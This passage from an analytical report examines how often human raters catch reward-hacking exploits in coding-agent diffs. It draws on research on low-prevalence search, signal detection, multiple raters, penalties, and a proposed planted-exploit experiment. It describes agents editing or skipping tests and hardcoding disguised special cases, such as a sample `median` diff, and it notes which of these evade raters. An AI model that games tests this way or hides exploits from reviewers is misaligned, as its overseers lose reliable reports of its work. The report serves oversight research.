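A record of the agent's actions might supply that missing evidence. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies, each with 12 people, on an agent that carries out tasks in a web browser. People who accepted a wrong answer often justified it by saying that the agent had followed a reasonable process. One participant believed a log entry that three items were in a shopping cart when the browser had added only two. A redesigned display helped people find errors faster but did not meaningfully improve accuracy, and people using it were more confident when they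 missed an error. Raters who read an agent's whole record may have the same trouble, although a command that rewrites a test is easier to notice than a wrong price.

Training is the only reason in the table that could keep lowering recall over time. Wen and colleagues found that people caught a model's mistakes less often after it was trained on imitated human approval. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, concludes that more capable models exploit their scoring in more sophisticated ways and that successful cheating during training reinforces the behaviour. If so, recall measured on this year's exploits may overstate recall on next year's.

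### Do people miss exploits because they are rare?

People often miss things they seldom encounter. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect and study it with visual search, in which someone looks for a target, such as a weapon in an X-ray of a bag, and reports whether it is there. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* summarises the first such experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, in which the share of missed targets rose from 7% to 30% as prevalence fell from 50% to 1%.

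Experts show the effect too. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital screening service's normal work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later reviewed the same 100 cases as a single set, half of which showed cancer. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers during normal work than in this review. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, airport screeners are also susceptible, and drivers notice road hazards less often when hazards become rare.

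Signal detection theory separates two possible causes. Sensitivity is how well a person can distinguish targets from everything else, and the criterion is how much evidence they require before reporting one. With z as the function that converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve, the definitions are:

sensitivity = z(recall) − z(false-alarm rate)

criterion = −[z(recall) + z(false-alarm rate)] / 2

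*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people required much more evidence before reporting one (a standardised difference of 1.80, 95% interval 1.46 to 2.14). Sensitivity did not change reliably. Smaller studies reported larger effects, so publication bias may have inflated the average, but the researchers still expect most future studies to find a shift in the same direction.

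The middle rater in the queue, with a recall of 50% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, has a sensitivity of 1.28 and a criterion of 0.64. The next table shows what happens if the criterion moves by half a unit in either direction while sensitivity stays the same. Half a unit is an arbitrary choice, because the standardised difference of 1.80 can't be converted to this scale without knowing how much people varied.

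| Criterion | Recall | False-alarm rate | Exploits caught | Sound diffs flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 50% | 10% | 25 | 95 | 21% |
| 1.14 (more evidence required) | 31% | 4% | 15 | 36 | 30% |
| 0.14 (less evidence required) | 69% | 22% | 35 | 206 | 14% |

A stricter criterion raises the rater's precision from 21% to 30%, but the rater then misses 35 of the 50 exploits. Anyone who checked only the flagged diffs would think the rater had improved.

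Whether reading code produces the same shift is unknown. It might, because Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute misses mainly to people's thoughts drifting from the task, which could easily happen to someone reading their fortieth sound diff. Visual search also resembles scanning a file list for a changed test. It is less like working out whether a condition is too narrow, where a rater can look straight at the exploit and not recognise it.

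Feedback is a stronger reason for doubt. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people learned after every trial whether they had been right, presumably because they kept hearing that "nothing there" was correct. Raters rarely get such feedback. In some experiments where people sorted items into categories without feedback, the criterion moved the other way, and people started to count doubtful examples as clear ones became rare. A rater who seldom sees a deleted test might begin to flag harmless changes to assertions, which would produce the bottom row of the table.

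Exploits are also too common in some queues for the effect to matter. Most experiments with rare targets used a prevalence of 2% to 5%, and few went above 10%, but agents exploited the checker in nearly a quarter of the runs in Gomez's baseline.

The agent experiment provides weak evidence that recent experience affects how people judge code. Participants repaired 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came immediately after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with sound code came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it may not replicate. The repair rate also rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after participants had seen how their first three solutions performed. Practice could explain this increase, but the results also showed participants that faults were common, since the agent's code was wrong in two of every three tasks.

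Attempts to make people miss fewer rare targets in visual search have had limited success. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven methods that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including slower responses and two people searching together. The only one that increased detection inserted short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, between long stretches of rare ones, and it also raised false alarms. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, extra reward for rare targets helped people detect them, although prevalence affected performance more than reward did. An organisation could try both methods by planting exploits and paying reviewers a bonus for each one they find.

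### Four kinds of exploit

An average recall for all exploits would conceal large differences. An open test edit changes a test in a way that a reader can recognise without understanding the task. Kim and colleagues list several examples, such as a marker that skips an existing test, and a submission that changes only test files. A subtle test edit leaves a working test that accepts too much. Plain stored answers are visible as literal test inputs or a table of results. A disguised special case uses a condition that could belong to a real solution, such as this one in the invented `median` task:

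```diff
 def median(values):
     s = sorted(values)
+    if len(s) == 4:
+        return (s[1] + s[2]) / 2
     return s[len(s) // 2]
```

The function is now correct for every list of four numbers, including the one in the test, and still wrong for lists of two or six.

The table assigns the three input values to these exploits. The assignments are predictions based on judgement, and no study has tested them.

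| Exploit | Example in the `median` task | Recall if asked only whether the change is good | Recall if told what to look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open test edit | A skip marker on the even-length test | 0.5 | 0.7 or more |
| Subtle test edit | A tolerance of 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.5 |
| Plain stored answers | `if s == [1, 2, 3, 10]` | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Disguised special case | `if len(s) == 4` | 0.15 | 0.15 to 0.5 |

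An instruction should most reliably improve detection of open test edits, because a rater who opens every changed test will see the skip marker and needs no special knowledge to question it. The low value for subtle edits is based on the share of test bugs that reviewers found when they saw production code first. Telling the rater to compare old and new assertions should help at least as much as showing reviewers the tests first did.

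Both kinds of hardcoding require the rater to connect a condition with a test that the diff may not show, and a disguised special case doesn't even contain a value that would give it away. *EvilGenie* also reports that agents frequently combine a general algorithm with an exploit, so most of the code the rater checks may be sound. A rater told to look for special cases would then produce a list of conditions and still have to test each one.

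If the four kinds were equally common, an instructed rater with the lower detection rate for disguised cases would catch 51% of all exploits. That overall rate is similar to ordinary recall for bugs, but the rater would miss 85% of the disguised cases.

A diff with two exploits gives the rater two chances to notice a problem. In the dataset for *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, about 39% of the records have more than one type of exploit, most commonly an altered test together with code aimed at particular test cases. A model generated these records on request, so real agents may combine exploits more or less often. If a rater catches a subtle test edit with probability 0.5 and a disguised special case with probability 0.15, and the two are independent, they notice at least one of them in 57.5% of diffs with both (1 − 0.5 × 0.85).

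### Adding raters

Several raters can catch more exploits than one rater can, but the gain depends on whether they miss the same exploits and on how the organisation combines their verdicts. If three raters each have recall r and miss exploits independently, the chance that at least one of them reports a given exploit is 1 − (1 − r)³.

| Recall of one rater | At least one of three flags the exploit | At least two of three flag it |
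|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 39% | 6% |
| 0.5 | 87.5% | 50% |
| 0.7 | 97% | 78% |

Acting on any single flag raises the false-alarm rate from 10% to 27%. In the queue of 1,000 diffs, raters with the middle detection rate would catch about 44 exploits and wrongly flag 257 sound diffs, for a precision of 15%. Compared with a single rater at that detection rate, a majority vote has the same recall, but it reduces the false-alarm rate to 2.8% and raises precision to 48%. It works poorly for exploits that raters seldom notice, because when each rater catches 15% of them, requiring two flags catches almost none.

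Independence is the doubtful assumption. Suppose that 30% of the exploits are invisible to everyone, and one rater's overall recall is still 50%. That rater must catch 0.5 / 0.7 = 71% of the visible exploits. Three raters then reach:

0.7 × [1 − (1 − 0.714)³] = 68%

This is well below 87.5%, and adding raters cannot raise it above 70%. The same problem makes capture-recapture underestimate the number of defects that no rater found.

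Two readers in breast screening can miss the same cancers. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* reports that the second reader missed 45 cancers, 32 of which the first reader, an AI system, had also missed. If their misses were independent, this overlap would imply that the AI missed about 71% of all cancers, which would make it useless for screening. The AI's judgement could have influenced the second reader, so the overlap may be larger than two raters working separately would produce.

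The file-position experiment suggests that when reviewers miss the same defect, the difficulty of the defect matters more than the skill of the reviewers. Of its 106 participants, 26 found both bugs and 30 found neither. If the two finds were independent, about 25 would have found both and 29 neither, so someone who found one bug was hardly more likely than anyone else to find the other. For the same reason, choosing raters by their score on a few planted exploits might accomplish little, though two bugs are limited evidence of how consistently people perform.

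Combining a rater with a different method is a better way to avoid shared misses. A file comparison finds every altered test that a tired rater overlooks, and a held-out test can expose a special case that looks correct to every rater.

### How much a rater can read

A rater who spends 50 minutes on a diff covers about 333 lines at 400 lines an hour, and about 167 at 200 lines an hour, the rate at which developers in the reading-speed data found more than half of the defects. At the pace of Basili and Selby's professionals, the rater covers about 67 lines. These figures assume that the rater reads the whole time and never runs the code or looks up a function.

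Suppose a diff has 1,000 lines and an exploit is equally likely to be anywhere in it. A rater who reads 333 lines and catches half of the exploits in them has an overall recall of about 17%. If the tests come first and all the test changes fit within those 333 lines, recall for test edits stays at 50%, and recall drops only for exploits in the production code.

Short diffs take a manageable amount of time to review. The median pull request at the company that doubled its output had 61 lines, which a reviewer would read in about 9 minutes at 400 lines an hour or 46 minutes at the professionals' pace. A queue of 1,000 such diffs would take about 150 hours at the faster pace or 760 at the slower one. The difference in speed may matter less than it appears, because the professionals had to read whole programs and a diff shows only the changed lines and a little context.

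In a survey reported in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 140 of 202 developers (69%) agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code agents write. Only 20% of respondents logged or audited the agent's actions, so most had no systematic record to check instead. In the agent experiment, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. Repairing a defect takes time, so the difference doesn't prove that another five minutes would have helped the others find it.

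### When an exploit pays

If raters' verdicts become a reward, their recall also affects what the model learns. Suppose that an exploit scores 1 when the rater misses it and 0 when the rater catches it, and that an honest attempt scores 1 with probability q and otherwise 0. With recall r, the exploit scores 1 − r on average and the honest attempt scores q. The exploit therefore pays when:

1 − r > q

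At the middle recall, exploits pay on any task that the agent would solve honestly less than half the time. Hard tasks are therefore the most likely to teach a model to cheat. An organisation could respond by subtracting a penalty P whenever the rater catches an exploit. The condition then becomes:

1 − r − rP > q

False alarms make the penalty less effective because it also falls on honest work. If the rater wrongly flags honest attempts with probability f, whether or not they succeed, an honest attempt scores (1 − f)q − fP on average. To make an exploit unprofitable even on a task that the agent can't solve at all, the penalty has to exceed (1 − r) / (r − f). These are the calculated values:

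| Recall | No penalty: exploit pays if q is below | Penalty of 1: exploit pays if q is below | Penalty needed on unsolvable tasks, no false alarms | Penalty needed with 10% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 5.7 | 17 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | Never pays | 1 | 1.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.30 | Never pays | 0.43 | 0.5 |

The two middle columns ignore false alarms. At the middle and high values, a moderate penalty is enough. At the low value, the penalty must be very large because the rater flags exploits only slightly more often than honest work. If r and f were equal, no penalty would work.

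A single penalty can also push a model from one exploit to another. Suppose q is 0.3 and the penalty is 1, again with no false alarms. On average, an open test edit with a recall of 0.7 scores −0.4, an honest attempt scores 0.3, and a disguised special case with a recall of 0.15 scores 0.7. Training would discourage open test edits and reward the disguised special case more than honest work.

The model leaves out the chance that an exploit fails the tests. If an exploit passes with probability s, and the rater catches exploits equally often whether or not they pass, the first condition becomes s(1 − r) > q. This makes exploits less attractive. The Qwen Team found that its model solved fewer tasks in runs where it tampered with tests. The conditions describe average scores in training and don't assume that an agent calculates its odds.

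*hacktrace* shows that penalties can work when detection is accurate, and the penalised model kept producing honest, correct solutions. But the detector distinguished exploits from honest work almost perfectly, so a penalty based on human verdicts would probably work less well.

### Is recall for bugs a reasonable starting point?

The best argument for using bug recall as the baseline is that rating agent code and reviewing human code share most of their steps. The rater reads someone else's diff, decides what each line does, compares it with the task and has to notice a problem that the tests did not reveal. Over four decades, across different languages, programs and groups of people, average recall in such work has often been between 40% and 60%. Recall in the experiment with a coding agent was 39%, just below that range. Anyone who claims that a single rater will catch nearly every exploit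 would need to explain why exploits are so much easier to notice than other defects. The alternatives to this baseline are also worse, since agreement between annotators and the precision of automatic flags don't account for exploits that everyone missed.

The best argument against using these rates to predict recall for exploits is that recall depends on how hard the defects are to notice, and nobody knows this for exploits. Ordinary bugs are accidents, but an exploit that survives training has already passed whatever check the developers used, so how hard it is to notice depends on the raters themselves. More experiments on accidental bugs would not measure that. Even among ordinary defects, the rates vary widely. In the agent experiment, participants resolved the silent defect 8% of the time in one task and 75% in another, so an average near 50% is little help in predicting recall for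 a particular exploit.

The second argument is stronger for giving a number, especially for disguised special cases. The first is strong enough to justify planning for many misses. It also supports using measures that improved bug detection, such as clear instructions and showing the tests first, because they take little effort and would do little harm if exploits turned out to be easy to catch.

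### An experiment with planted exploits

Researchers could replace most of these calculations with one experiment. It would resemble the mammography study by Evans and colleagues, in which known cases entered an ordinary stream of work. Paid raters would each judge 160 agent diffs from real projects. The researchers would know which diffs contained an exploit, and would randomly assign each rater to one of three arms:

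| Arm | Instruction | Diffs with an exploit |
|---|---|---|
| General | Decide whether the change is good enough to accept | 8 of 160 (5%) |
| Specific | The same, and check for test edits and hardcoded outputs | 8 of 160 (5%) |
| Specific, frequent exploits | The same as in the specific arm | 80 of 160 (50%) |

Comparing the first two arms would show what the instruction adds, and comparing the last two would show whether rarity lowers recall. Raters would consent to a study that might include planted changes, but would not learn how many there were or get feedback until the end.

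The exploits would come from a pool of 80, with 20 of each of the four kinds. Each rater in the first two arms would receive two of each kind, drawn at random. Some exploits should come from agents, because those that people invent for an experiment may be easier to notice. Tasks whose tests contradict the description, as in ImpossibleBench, are a convenient source, since a solution that passes those tests can't satisfy the description. The sound diffs should come from corrected versions of similar tasks, because otherwise raters could learn to recognise the faulty tests instead of the exploits. The sound diffs should also include honest test edits and genuine special cases, the changes most likely to cause false alarms.

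The primary outcome would be recall, and a report would count only if it identified the exploit, not if it made a general complaint about the change. In *The effects of change decomposition on code review*, one author classified all the comments. In this study, two people who do not know which arm the rater was in should score each report separately. The researchers would also measure false alarms on sound diffs, reading time, confidence, and whether the rater opened the changed tests.

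Suppose recall is 50% with the general instruction and 65% with the specific one. To detect this difference with 80% power at the 5% significance level, the experiment needs about 167 independent judgements of exploits in each arm. Judgements by the same rater are not independent. If their correlation is 0.1 and each rater judges eight exploits, each arm needs 1 + 7 × 0.1 = 1.7 times as many judgements, or about 283 from 36 raters. The analysis should also allow for differences between exploits, so that a few very easy or very hard ones don't determine the result.

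With 36 raters, each arm would provide at least 72 judgements of each kind of exploit. A recall near 50% would have a 95% interval of about 12 points either way, or somewhat more because the same person makes several judgements. That is precise enough to distinguish a recall of 15% from one of 50%, but not to rank exploits with similar recall.

The three arms together would need 108 raters. At 20 minutes per diff, they would work about 5,760 hours, which would cost roughly $115,000 at the $20 an hour paid to the TRACE annotators. The predictions in the table of four exploits would be wrong if instructed raters caught fewer than half of the open test edits, or well over half of the disguised special cases.
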